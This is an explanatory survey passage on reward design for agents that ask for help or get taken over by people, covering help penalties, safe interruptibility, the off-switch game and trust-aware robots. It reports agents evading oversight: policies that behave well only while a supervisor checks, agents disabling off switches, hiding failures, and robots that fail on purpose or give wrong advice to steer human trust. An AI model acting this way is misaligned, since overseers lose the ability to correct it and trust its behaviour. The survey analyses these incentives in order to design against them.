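With the earlier figures ($V+L = 30$, $q = 0.95$ and $c = 3$), the agent should ask when its chance of success is below 0.85 if the team notices every failure. The threshold falls to 0.75 if the team notices half of them and to 0.45 if it notices one in five. If the team notices only one in ten, the agent never asks, even when it is certain to fail. The help penalty may be right in all these cases. Lowering it would bring back the missing requests but also cause needless ones on tasks where failures are easy to see.

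Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, studied a reward that penalizes failure far more than help. At every step, an agent either acts or asks, while a supervisor either trusts it or oversees it. The supervisor can change the action only if the agent asks while the supervisor is overseeing. Both receive the same reward. In a grid world with patches of lava, where both players were programs, an unsafe move subtracted 50 from the reward, and asking and overseeing subtracted 0.1 each. Ignoring later effects, asking and overseeing together therefore raise the expected reward if they have more than a 0.4% chance of preventing an unsafe move. During training, the share of violations fell from about 15% to zero, and the rates of asking and overseeing each fell from about 50% to 28%.

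That training reward counted every violation. If it had counted only one in a hundred, oversight would have raised the agent's expected reward only where the chance of an unsafe move was above 40%.

An agent can also remain silent when the penalties are accurate. If the supervisor never oversees, asking incurs a penalty of 0.1 and changes nothing, so the agent should not ask. If the agent never asks, overseeing also incurs a penalty of 0.1 and changes nothing. Overman and Bayati prove that a safe arrangement with the least possible oversight exists, but under the rules of their game, never asking and never overseeing is also stable. The players probably avoided this outcome because they began by asking and overseeing about half the time.

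Overman and Bayati also trained two language models, one as the agent and one as the supervisor, on 144 scenarios of software use. In one, a user asks for a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without giving an amount. Training again led the agent to ask and the supervisor to oversee mainly at risky steps. Because the supervisor was a language model, the test cannot show whether people would coordinate as well.

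If the agent almost never asks for help at the start of training, as in Li and colleagues' tests, lowering the penalty for asking may not get it to ask. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) measured a similar effect in whether a language model switches to another action after a familiar one fails. When the training text contained few examples of switching, reinforcement learning made switching even rarer.

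### Penalties that count the wrong thing

If a reward function counts messages instead of questions, an agent can score higher by packing several questions into one message. *Grounded in Reality* (2025) calls this the "shotgun effect", because more questions raise the chance that one hits a useful detail. Its reward discourages this in a similar way to Luo and colleagues', giving the largest bonus to a useful message that asks exactly one question.

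One such correction may not be enough. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a method that adds penalties during training. In a test on counselling conversations, the method added a penalty at step 15 for questions wrapped in hypotheticals and metaphors, one at step 30 for long restatements before a question, and one at step 37 for several questions in one reply.

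A penalty can also have no effect. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) describes language models that request information from one another. A model loses 0.10 for an invalid request, such as one for information it already has, and 0.10 for leaving an answerable request pending. It also loses 0.05 for every turn in which it speaks. But training compares each candidate response's reward with its group's average, and every candidate loses the same 0.05, so this deduction cancels out. In any method that compares attempts this way, including GRPO, a help penalty affects training only when some attempts in a group use more help than others.

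### A bonus for useful help

The alert reward from the Spot study creates the opposite incentive. Progress after useful help earns between 6 and 11, while a step of unaided progress earns 1. The table applies the formula to ten steps. It assumes that useful help adds 3 square metres and so earns 10.5, that this reward replaces the ordinary reward for the step, and that rewards are not discounted.

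| What the robot does in ten steps | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Explores without help throughout | 10 |
| Gets stuck for one step, gets useful help, explores for eight | 17.5 |
| Gets stuck for four steps, gets useful help, explores for five | 11.5 |
| Gets stuck for five steps, gets useful help, explores for four | 9.5 |
| Requests help while moving freely, gets useful help, explores for nine | 19.5 |
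| Stays stuck, raises an alert at every step, gets no reply | 10 |

A robot that could explore freely would therefore gain by getting stuck if help came within four steps. It would gain even more by raising an alert when nothing was wrong. If such an alert leads to helped progress with probability $a$ and otherwise earns −1, it earns more on average than a step of unaided exploration when $10.5a - (1-a) > 1$, or when $a$ is above about 17%. In the last row, the robot never explores and still earns as much as one that explores all the time.

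These figures come from an analysis of the formula, and Jiang and colleagues did not observe such behaviour. Their policy chooses only between carrying on and raising an alert, so it cannot steer the robot into a dead end. Its cautious training on recorded episodes should also make it less likely to raise alerts while the robot is moving freely. In the outdoor study, it raised fewer alerts than the fixed rule, and its alerts were concentrated in situations where the network predicted little progress without help. This concentration is better evidence against such behaviour than the lower total, because a policy can raise fewer alerts than a crude rule and still raise some unneeded ones that earn the bonus. A robot that controlled its own movement and learned from the same reward by trial and error would have neither the restricted choices nor the cautious training.

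A possible correction is to reward the robot only for progress beyond what it would have made alone. This removes most of the bonus for alerts during free movement. It does not stop a robot from getting stuck on purpose, because a stuck robot makes no progress alone, so all progress after help would count.

### Added rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Similar problems appear in agents that work without human help. Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe a soccer robot that earns extra reward for getting the ball, and this extra reward can add up to more than the reward for scoring. They also describe a bicycle-riding agent that earns extra reward for balancing and may ride in circles if turning towards its destination is risky.

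Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the added rewards that avoid this. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the potentials of the states in between cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

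If the potential is zero at the end of the task, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This term depends only on where the agent started, so the best policy stays the same.

Suppose a robot's potential is 10 when it is free and 0 when it is stuck, with a discount factor of 0.9. The added term is then $-10$ for getting stuck, $9$ for getting free, and $-1$ for staying free. Over two steps, a robot that gets stuck and then gets free receives a total of $-10 + 0.9 \times 9 = -1.9$ from this term. A robot that stays free receives the same total, $-1 - 0.9 = -1.9$, so getting stuck brings no advantage. The alert reward lacks this balance because it gives a large bonus for recovery and subtracts only 1 for each step without progress.

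Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the task, any added term that is not of this form, except one that only rescales the reward, may make a worse policy score best. Such a term may still do no harm in a particular task.

A help penalty is meant to change the best policy, as it did in the earlier worked example when the penalty for asking doubled. A designer could write the penalty in the potential form by setting $\Phi$ to $-\lambda$ times the number of requests so far. Without discounting, each request would then reduce the reward by $\lambda$. But the potential has to return to zero at the end of the task, which would cancel every penalty, so the burden on the person would not affect the best policy.

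The potential form suits terms that exist only to help the agent learn. A designer could give states under human control a potential of −λ, so that the robot loses λ at a takeover and regains it when the person returns control. None of the takeover penalties compared earlier includes such a refund. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding potential-based rewards leads to the same updates as starting the agent with different value estimates. A term with this refund can therefore speed up learning, but it can't teach the agent to prefer fewer takeovers once the estimates are accurate.

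### Avoiding places where a person would step in

Human takeovers can teach an agent to avoid a useful task, even without a penalty. In Orseau and Armstrong's example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, the operator shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work therefore earns an average of 0.5, not counting the time needed to go out, and a robot that learns from this average stays indoors. A takeover penalty of λ would lower the average to $0.5 - 0.5\lambda$.

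Orseau and Armstrong treat the interruption as a temporary change to the robot's policy instead of a part of the task. The policy the robot actually follows is

$$\theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \big(1 - \theta_t I(s)\big)\,\pi(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi$ is the robot's own policy, $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is the imposed one, and $I(s)$ gives the chance of an interruption in state $s$. The factor $\theta_t$ starts below 1, so that the robot can still try its own actions there, and rises towards 1. The robot is safely interruptible if its own policy still approaches the best policy for the task without interruptions. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes the aim as agents that neither seek nor avoid interruption.

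Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, is safely interruptible. The proof assumes a finite set of states that can all be reached from one another, bounded rewards, suitable learning rates, and endless exploration of every action in every state. Q-learning updates its estimate for an action using the value of the best next action. A related algorithm, Sarsa, uses the action actually taken next, which may be the operator's, so it needs a small change to become safely interruptible. In the warehouse, Q-learning bases its estimate for going outside on the reward for carrying a box, even on days when the operator shuts down the robot.

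A takeover penalty can undo this result, depending on which action it applies to. If the designer subtracts it from the reward for the operator's action, as PHIL does, Q-learning assigns a low value to being shut down and still favors carrying boxes. If the penalty applies to the robot's last action before the takeover, as in *RLIF* and *GAINS*, the average value of going outside falls to $1 - 0.5\lambda$, and the robot stays indoors when λ is above 0.8. This calculation assumes Q-learning that stores a separate value for each state and action, and the proof does not cover the neural networks that those robots use.

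Methods also differ in their aims. *RLIF* and similar methods treat a takeover as evidence that the agent made a mistake, so they train the agent to avoid takeovers, whereas Orseau and Armstrong assume that the task reward is already correct and that interruptions add nothing to it. Penalizing a takeover makes sense when a person stops a robot that is about to break a plug, but not when the person steps in only because the robot is outside in the rain.

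Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis to any case where the executed action may differ from the one the agent chose. They tested four algorithms on a task that an agent can do in simulation or in reality. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either setting. Before a real attempt, a supervisor simulates the agent's policy and aborts the attempt if the policy exploits the flaw. An aborted attempt earns −3. In 10% of episodes, the agent goes to the setting it did not choose. The last column of the table follows from these rules.

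| Algorithm | Chosen setting | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Honest behaviour, for comparison | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

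Virtual Sarsa updates its estimates using the next action its own policy would choose, while Empirical Sarsa uses the next action actually executed. Evolution strategies try variations of the whole policy and keep those with the highest total reward. Here, they produced a policy that behaves well during the supervisor's check and exploits the flaw afterwards. Each algorithm gave the same result in all 100 training runs. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

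A takeover penalty would strengthen the incentive to avoid oversight. If the supervisor made the agent complete the real task instead of aborting the attempt, Empirical Sarsa should choose the real task, because a corrected attempt earns 2 and exploiting the simulation earns only 1. With a takeover penalty above 1, the agent should return to the simulation, where nobody checks its actions.

Ignoring modified actions can also cause problems. In another test, Q-learning left its off switch alone but walked over a bottle of whisky that made its later actions partly random. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. Langlois and Everitt note that the designer can sometimes choose between these behaviours by choosing which action the agent records. Q-learning ignores the modification if the record contains the executed action, but if it contains the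 intended action, Q-learning treats the modification as a consequence of its action and learns to avoid it. The same applies to takeovers, so changing how the training data are stored can teach an agent to avoid them even if the reward stays the same.

### Penalties and the off switch

A robot that plans ahead might disable its off switch even if past takeovers haven't taught it to. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a single decision in which a robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a person can let it proceed or switch it off. The action is worth $U$ to the person, and switching the robot off is worth 0. The robot aims to maximise value for the person but is uncertain about $U$.

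If the person is rational, they stop the action exactly when $U$ is negative. Waiting is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)]$, which is never less than the value of acting immediately or switching off. Waiting is strictly better if $U$ could be either positive or negative. For example, if $U$ is 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, acting immediately is worth 4 and waiting is worth 8.

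Now subtract a takeover penalty of λ from the robot's reward whenever the person switches it off. Waiting beats acting immediately only when

$$\lambda < \mathbb{E}\big[-U \mid U < 0\big],$$

which means that the penalty must be smaller than the average harm from the actions the person would stop. In the example, waiting is worth $8 - 0.2\lambda$, so the robot bypasses the switch when λ is above 20.

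The robot's incentive to bypass the switch comes from a penalty λ that the robot counts and the person does not. If the person also loses λ by stopping the robot, a rational person stops it only when the harm would be greater than λ. Waiting is then worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U, -\lambda)]$, which is never less than the value of acting immediately. Most takeover penalties in robot learning are training signals that the person does not count.

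Human error makes the problem worse. Suppose the person wrongly stops a good action 10% of the time and wrongly allows a bad one 10% of the time. Waiting is then worth 6.8, and the person switches off the robot 26% of the time. A penalty of about 11 is now enough to make the robot bypass the switch. If the robot is certain of $U$, even a small chance of human error can make bypassing the switch the better choice when there is no penalty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error.

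The model covers one decision, and the person's response is the robot's only source of information about $U$. If it had another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself. Making the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies gives it more reason to wait, but also makes it less useful.

### Remedies and their limits

To counter silence, a designer can add a penalty $F$ for failures that the agent did not report and someone later finds. This restores the correct threshold for asking when

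$$F = \frac{(1-d)(V+L)}{d}.$$

If $V+L = 30$ and checks find one failure in five, $F$ is 120. Any larger penalty also makes reporting a failure better than hiding it. If checks find only one failure in a hundred, $F$ is 2,970, and training would depend on rare, very large penalties. The agent may also shift towards failures that the checks miss, which lowers $d$ and makes the penalty too small again.

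Larger penalties for failure can make a learning agent too cautious. Suppose a language model earns 1 for a correct answer, loses λ for a wrong one, and earns 0 for declining to answer. The best policy is to answer when the chance of being right is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) shows how training can fail to find this policy. If the model starts by answering nearly everything and loses reward on average, training lowers its overall tendency to answer. As that tendency approaches zero, the learning signal fades, and so does the term that normally pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. An agent that loses little reward by asking for help might similarly end up asking about everything.

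Designers can address the problem with the bonus for useful help by keeping the cost of help in deployment out of the training signal. The agent can learn to predict its chances of success with and without help, and a separate rule can then compare the difference with the current cost of interrupting the person. The designer can update that cost without retraining the agent. The score-based rule in the Spot simulations also separated prediction from the decision, but it used fixed thresholds instead of a cost. It explored slightly less than the full method, so ignoring later consequences may lose some performance. The separation also fails if the agent predicts poorly in the situations where it most needs help.

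Without a penalty for takeovers, as in HIL-SERL, the agent has no direct incentive to avoid people. In the *Res-HIL* test on the easy peg task, however, learning was slower and less stable without the penalty. An agent may also come to rely on being rescued if it earns the full reward for a task that the person saved, and it could gain by failing on purpose so that people trust it less and step in sooner. Ending the episode at each takeover would remove the credit for the rescue, but the agent would also lose any reward it could have earned afterwards. That loss amounts to a takeover penalty whose size the designer did not choose.

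## How people decide when to step in

People decide whether to take over from an agent based on what they could lose, how much they trust the agent, and what they can see it doing. A takeover penalty changes only the agent's reward, which people never see, so a designer who wants fewer takeovers needs to understand how people make this decision.

### Whether to let the robot carry the glass

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) studies when people step in as a robot arm clears three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. When the arm reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or pick up the object themselves. Each outcome earns the team a number of points, which determine the last column of the table.

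| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person takes over | Let the robot try if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Can | 2 | −4 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Glass | 3 | −9 | 0 | 3/4 |

If the robot succeeds with probability $p$, letting it carry the glass is worth $3p - 9(1-p) = 12p - 9$, which is positive when $p > 3/4$. For the can, the value is $6p - 4$ and the threshold is 2/3. Dropping a sealed bottle loses nothing, so the person should let the robot try however unlikely it is to succeed. This is the same rule as for a single request, with the roles reversed.

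Now suppose a takeover carries a 3-point penalty. Taking over the glass is then worth −3, so the person should let the robot try when $12p - 9 > -3$, or when $p$ is above 1/2. But if the designer subtracts the 3 points only from the robot's reward, the person's threshold stays at 3/4, because the penalty doesn't affect them. If the robot succeeds 60% of the time, an attempt is worth −1.8 to both. The person should then take over, since a takeover is worth 0 to them, even though the robot would get a higher expected reward from trying than the −3 it gets from a takeover.

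The original points already penalize takeovers. The team earns 3 points if the robot clears the glass from the table and none if the person does, though the result is the same. Chen and colleagues chose these values because a robot success saves the person effort. Subtracting another 3 points for a takeover would count that effort twice.

### From trust to takeovers

The person does not know $p$ and has to guess it. Chen and colleagues assume that the guess depends on the person's trust in the robot, $\theta$, which they measured from 1 to 7 with a four-question survey. Their model is

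$$\theta_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(a_e\theta_t + c_e,\ \sigma_e), \qquad b_j = S(u_j\theta_t + v_j), \qquad P(\text{let it try}) = S\big(b_j r^{\text{S}}_j + (1-b_j)\, r^{\text{F}}_j\big),$$

where $S(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The first formula updates trust after an event $e$, such as the robot lifting a bottle. The second turns trust into a belief $b_j$ that the robot will succeed with object $j$. The third uses that belief and the points for success and failure, $r^{\text{S}}_j$ and $r^{\text{F}}_j$, to give the chance that the person holds back. The other constants come from data.

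The threshold in this model is gradual. Someone who gives the robot a 75% chance with the glass lets it try half the time. If they give it a 90% chance, they let it try 86% of the time, and at 60%, only 14%. The formula works less well when little is at stake. Someone certain that the robot will lift a bottle expects 1 point, and $S(1)$ is 0.73, so the model predicts that they will take over needlessly 27% of the time.

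Chen and colleagues fitted the model to 222 people who watched videos of the robot and chose what to do. Trust rose when the robot succeeded and fell when it failed, with a larger fall if trust had been high. After a takeover, trust stayed level or dropped slightly. The model predicted people's choices only a little better than a model with a fixed belief for each object (a log-likelihood of −153.4 against −156.4), although it has about twice as many constants to fit. The stakes clearly affected takeovers in these data, but there is only modest evidence that trust did too.

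A robot that plans with this model lifts the bottles first, so that the person sees it succeed while little is at stake, and leaves the glass until last. Chen and colleagues compared it with a robot that ignored trust and started with the most valuable object, the glass. In an online experiment with 201 people, those with the trust-aware robot took over the can 54% less often and the glass 31% less often. In an experiment with a real robot arm and 20 people, nobody took over the can from the trust-aware robot, and people took over the glass 71% less often. Team scores were significantly higher with the trust-aware robot in both experiments.

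The robot always succeeded in these experiments, so every takeover lost points and more trust could only help. Participants received a flat payment (\$1 online and \$10 in the laboratory), so they would have lost no money if a glass had broken. A fixed rule of starting with the objects that are safe to drop would have produced much the same behaviour as the planner. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the order in which the robot handled the objects than for the trust model.

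The same plan could harm the person if the robot were less capable. Because the model has a single trust score, success with the bottles also raises the person's belief that the robot can handle the glass. A robot that succeeds with the glass 60% of the time and loses 3 points for a takeover gains by building trust with the bottles and then attempting the glass. The person, however, loses an average of 1.8 points per attempt. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019) points out that a robot can exploit a user's trust if its objective differs from the user's. A takeover penalty that the person does not share creates such a difference.

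### Failing on purpose

*Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) defines calibrated trust as trust that matches what the system can do, and over-trust as trust that exceeds it. Chen and colleagues simulated over-trust in a robot arm that drops the glass 90% of the time. They allowed the robot to fail on purpose and cut the reward for a bottle to 0.3. In the best policy they found, the robot starts with the can. If the person lets the robot take it, the robot infers that trust is high and deliberately fails with the bottles, so that the person will step in when it reaches for the glass. If the person takes over the can, the robot doesn't fail on purpose.

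The points explain this policy. An attempt at the glass has an expected value of $0.1 \times 3 - 0.9 \times 9 = -7.8$, while failing with three bottles loses at most 0.9. Without discounting, the deliberate failures are worthwhile if they raise the chance of a takeover at the glass by about 12 percentage points. At the original reward of 1 per bottle, they would have to raise it by 38 percentage points.

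Over 10,000 simulated runs, this policy averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a policy that maximised trust. Maximising trust is therefore not always best for the team. The comparison does not show how much the deliberate failures helped, because it includes no policy that maximised points without them. Also, no participant worked with a robot that failed on purpose.

The robot deceives the person, and this undermines its own model, which assumes that people do not expect deception and so treat each failure as evidence of the robot's ability. Someone who discovers the trick can no longer learn much from a dropped bottle or a successful lift. Even someone who never discovers it is left with the false belief that the robot struggles with bottles, when only the glass is risky. Chen and colleagues note that their arm cannot speak, but a warning light or a help request before the glass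 would give the person the right information, and a designer should try those first.

*The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025) compared straightforward handovers with playfully deceptive ones. People enjoyed the deceptive robot more and rated it slightly more competent, but they also rated it less reliable, ethical, transparent, benevolent and safe. A single trust score would hide this split between competence and the other kinds of trust. Hidden deception about a robot's ability might well do more damage than open teasing, but the study did not test this.

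A robot can also manipulate people when nobody gave it the option of failing. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that scans buildings for threats and advises a person whether to put on heavy protective gear. They compared two assumptions about people who distrust the robot, who either ignore its advice or do the opposite. Under the second assumption, a robot that maximised only the mission reward sometimes gave deliberately wrong advice so that the person would do the right thing. Their correction adds a bonus whenever the robot's action increases trust,

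$$R_k = R^{\text{mission}}_k + w_k\,\mathbb{1}[\text{trust rises}],$$

with a weight $w_k$ that shrinks as the mission goes on. In the simulations, the bonus helped establish trust without greatly reducing the mission reward. Trust rises in this model only when the advice proves correct, so the bonus rewards accuracy. In a model where people also trust a robot for sounding confident, the same bonus would reward that instead.

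### Paying people to decide for themselves

A designer can change the person's threshold directly by changing what the person gains or loses. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tested this with people who could accept an AI system's answer or work out their own. Working out an answer takes effort worth $e$, which plays the same part as the cost of help in the rule for a single request. If a right answer earns $V$ and a wrong one loses $L$, a person who would be right with probability $P_{\text{H}}$ should accept the AI's answer when its chance of being right, $P_{\text{AI}}$, is at least $P_{\text{H}} - e/(V+L)$. A rational person therefore sometimes accepts an answer that is less likely to be right than their own would be. If the person also earns a bonus $B$ for each correct answer they work out themselves, the condition becomes

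$$P_{\text{AI}} \ge P_{\text{H}} + \frac{BP_{\text{H}} - e}{V+L}.$$

A bonus of $e/P_{\text{H}}$ offsets the effort, so the person accepts the AI's answer exactly when it is at least as likely to be right as their own.

In the experiment, 180 people had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted images into 16 categories. They saw the AI's answer and confidence, then accepted the answer or chose a category from the full list. Holstein and colleagues assigned 60 people to each of three payment schemes, all with a maximum of £1.80. The standard scheme paid 6p for a correct answer. The fixed-bonus scheme paid 3p, plus 3p if the person had chosen from the list. The targeted scheme paid 3p, plus 6p for choosing correctly from the list when the AI's confidence was below 50%.

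People and the AI did about equally well on ten images, the AI did better on another ten, and people did better on ten others. In the table, "accepted" means that the person took the AI's answer without trying the image.

| Who does better | Accepted: standard | Accepted: fixed bonus | Accepted: targeted bonus | Correct: standard | Correct: fixed bonus | Correct: targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
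| About equal | 48.5% | 17.7% | 32.4% | 61.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% |
| The AI | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| People | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

Both bonuses made people rely less on the AI where it was typically wrong, but they reduced reliance even more where it was typically right. With the targeted bonus, acceptance fell by 9 percentage points on the images where people did better and by 21 points on those where the AI did better.

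Under the formula, the bonuses appear to have been too large. Suppose effort is worth 1p and the person is right half the time. Wrong answers carried no fine, so $L = 0$. Under the standard scheme, the person should accept an answer with at least a 33% chance of being right. The fixed bonus raises this threshold to 67%. On images with the targeted bonus, the threshold is above 100%, so the person should never accept. With a payment of 3p for a correct answer, a bonus of 2p would have put the threshold at 50%.

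Holstein and colleagues set the fixed bonus by assuming people need 20 seconds to work out an image. Participants with the fixed bonus chose from the list for most images and still averaged 27 images in five minutes, or about 11 seconds each. The images therefore probably took less effort than the bonus was meant to repay.

People were correct more often on the images where the AI did better, even though they accepted fewer of its answers. They saw the AI's answer before turning to the list, so they could pick the same category and collect the bonus. Answers chosen from the list matched the AI's 45% of the time with the fixed bonus, 32% with the targeted bonus and 17% under the standard scheme. Some matches must be honest agreement, but several participants wrote that they chose from the list for the money even when they agreed with the AI. People can therefore still be relying on the AI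 when they accept few of its answers.

Overall accuracy was 64.3% under the standard scheme, 63.2% with the fixed bonus and 65.3% with the targeted bonus. Holstein and colleagues report both differences from the standard scheme as highly significant, but that is doubtful. The targeted bonus raised accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations, which in two groups of 60 would normally give a $t$ statistic of about 0.5. The reported value is 5.0, presumably because the weighting of participants made the sample seem much larger than it was. The overall fall in acceptance was about 15 times as large as the gain in accuracy and would be clear in any analysis.

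People with the targeted bonus also reported a higher workload and completed fewer images, averaging 23.6 versus 25.4 under the standard scheme. Multiplying by accuracy gives roughly 15.4 correct answers per person with the targeted bonus and 16.3 without it. In a job where speed matters, the targeted bonus might reduce useful output.

### Takeovers follow a loss of progress

People who supervise a robot also judge it over time. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people, all familiar with remote control, as they supervised a simulated arm learning three tasks. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 steps, roughly 40,000 of them under human control.

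Teegavarapu and colleagues measured progress by training a reference policy for each task and using its value estimate, $V^*(s)$. The only reward is 1, given on success, so $V^*$ is roughly $\gamma^d$, where $d$ is the number of steps still needed. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state 50 steps from success has a value of about 0.61.

In the recorded data, the value of the state had usually levelled off or fallen over the steps before a person took over. The quality of the robot's current action was less informative, because it was about the same whether or not a person took over. Many simulated supervisors nevertheless take over when that action is much worse than the best one available. Teegavarapu and colleagues instead base their model on progress, which they define as the change in $V^*$ over the last $k$ steps. In their model, a takeover is more likely whenever progress is below a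 threshold, $\delta$.

The best fit used $k = 9$ steps and $\delta = -0.158$. Because $\delta$ is negative, a robot has to get further from success, not just stand still, to fall below the threshold, for example by going from 50 steps away to about 80.

They tested the model on data they had not used to fit it. Precision is the share of predicted takeovers that happened, and recall is the share of actual takeovers that the model predicted.

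| Model of the supervisor | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Takes over at random, at the observed rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Takes over when the current action is poor | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Takes over when recent progress is poor | 17.5% | 60.6% |

Recent progress was the best predictor of when people stepped in, but more than four in five of its predictions were wrong. Differences in patience and attention probably explain some of the remaining variation. The result may also partly reflect the participants' training, since the researchers first taught them how to intervene and describe them as stepping in when the robot made too little progress.

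If people react to several steps of lost progress, the last action before a takeover, which *RLIF* penalises, need not be the mistake.

The corrections were also far from ideal. According to the reference policy, an average corrective action led to a route 3.16 times as long as the best one, compared with 1.91 times for the same kind of action in a recorded demonstration. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than it started. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. These results may be partly due to the control device, which could not rotate the gripper.

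### A bonus for the steps a person controls

The Q-OIL algorithm is based on the finding from the data that corrections are useful hints but poor examples to copy. It adds a bonus $b$ to every step the person controls, instead of penalising the takeover, and this encourages the robot to try similar actions. The algorithm does not use the progress model, which serves only to simulate supervisors.

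The danger is that the robot learns to provoke takeovers. Suppose the bonus is 0.025 per step and a takeover lasts ten steps. An ordinary critic passes later rewards back to earlier actions, so the action just before the takeover gains about 0.24, almost a quarter of the reward for success. Q-OIL prevents this with two critics, which learn towards the targets

$$Q_{\text{task}}:\ r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a'), \qquad\qquad Q_{\text{opt}}:\ r + b\,I + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a'),$$

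where $I$ is 1 if the person is in control. The robot chooses actions with $Q_{\text{opt}}$, but both critics estimate the future with $Q_{\text{task}}$, which contains no bonus. A corrective action therefore gains 0.025, and the mistake that led to it gains nothing. The robot also copies the corrections, with a small weight of 0.1. As takeovers become rarer, the bonus affects a smaller share of the training data.

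Success was stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5 when Teegavarapu and colleagues kept the critics separate, but it fell as the bonus grew when they removed the separation.

The experiments on a two-armed robot test the bonus most clearly because they compare the same algorithm with and without it ($b = 0$). The robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 attempts with the bonus and in none without it. It poured coffee beans from a test tube in seven of ten attempts with the bonus and three of ten without. With the bonus, people controlled 18% of training steps in the first task and 11% in the second, compared with 25% and 24% without it. These figures seem to come from one training run per method, so chance could explain part of the difference.

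### When the person and the agent both adapt

An assistant that overrides people faces the same problem from the other side, because it has to predict whether they will accept the override. Natarajan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation*, studied this in a game where a person steers a robot across a frozen lake with hidden slippery squares. The person recognises these squares 90% of the time in clear areas but only 40% of the time in fog, while the robot is right 75% of the time everywhere. The robot can block the person's move or replace it with its own, and the person can then accept or oppose this. The team's score is

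$$80 - \text{steps} - 10 \times \text{falls} - 2 \times \text{sensor uses} + 30 \text{ for reaching the goal}.$$

In the first study, with 30 people, the robot used the same rule for when to intervene but varied what it did. Teams scored highest when it replaced the person's move, yet most people ranked that robot last. They preferred a robot that only blocked the move and explained why, although explanations did not significantly improve the score. The score has no penalty for overrides, so a designer who relied on it would choose the robot that most people ranked last.

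Natarajan and colleagues then built a robot that estimates how likely each person is to comply. The simplest version of such an estimate would start at 50% and rise to 67% after the person accepts three interventions and opposes one. The robot simulates the person's likely responses before choosing whether and how to intervene. In a second study with 28 new people, this robot scored higher than the fixed rule, and 68% of the 25 people whose data the researchers analysed liked it best. But one of the robots it was compared with was designed to make the team fail. Each person also played only two rounds with each robot, so the study can't show whether people would keep complying over weeks of use.

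A designer who penalises takeovers also has to allow for changes in trust. Suppose the table-clearing arm improves from 60% to 90% success with the glass, but the person still believes it succeeds 60% of the time. In Chen and colleagues' model, the person still takes over 86% of the time, so they rarely see the improvement, and taking over doesn't raise their trust. The designer could let the arm practise with an unbreakable glass and show the person the results.

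Overestimating the arm is more dangerous than underestimating it. If the arm still succeeds only 60% of the time but the person comes to believe it succeeds 90% of the time, takeovers fall from 86% to 14%. A robot that learns from takeover penalties then receives, on average, about a sixth of the usual penalty for the same risky attempt, so it may learn that the attempt is acceptable.

A useful model of the person would therefore keep the person's costs and rewards separate from the robot's, and use the person's belief about whether the robot will succeed at each kind of task instead of one trust score. It would also include the robot's recent progress and the person's past responses to overrides, and update all of these during use. Even the best of these models predicts individual takeovers poorly, so the designer should check that the agent's policy still works when the person steps in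 earlier or later than expected.

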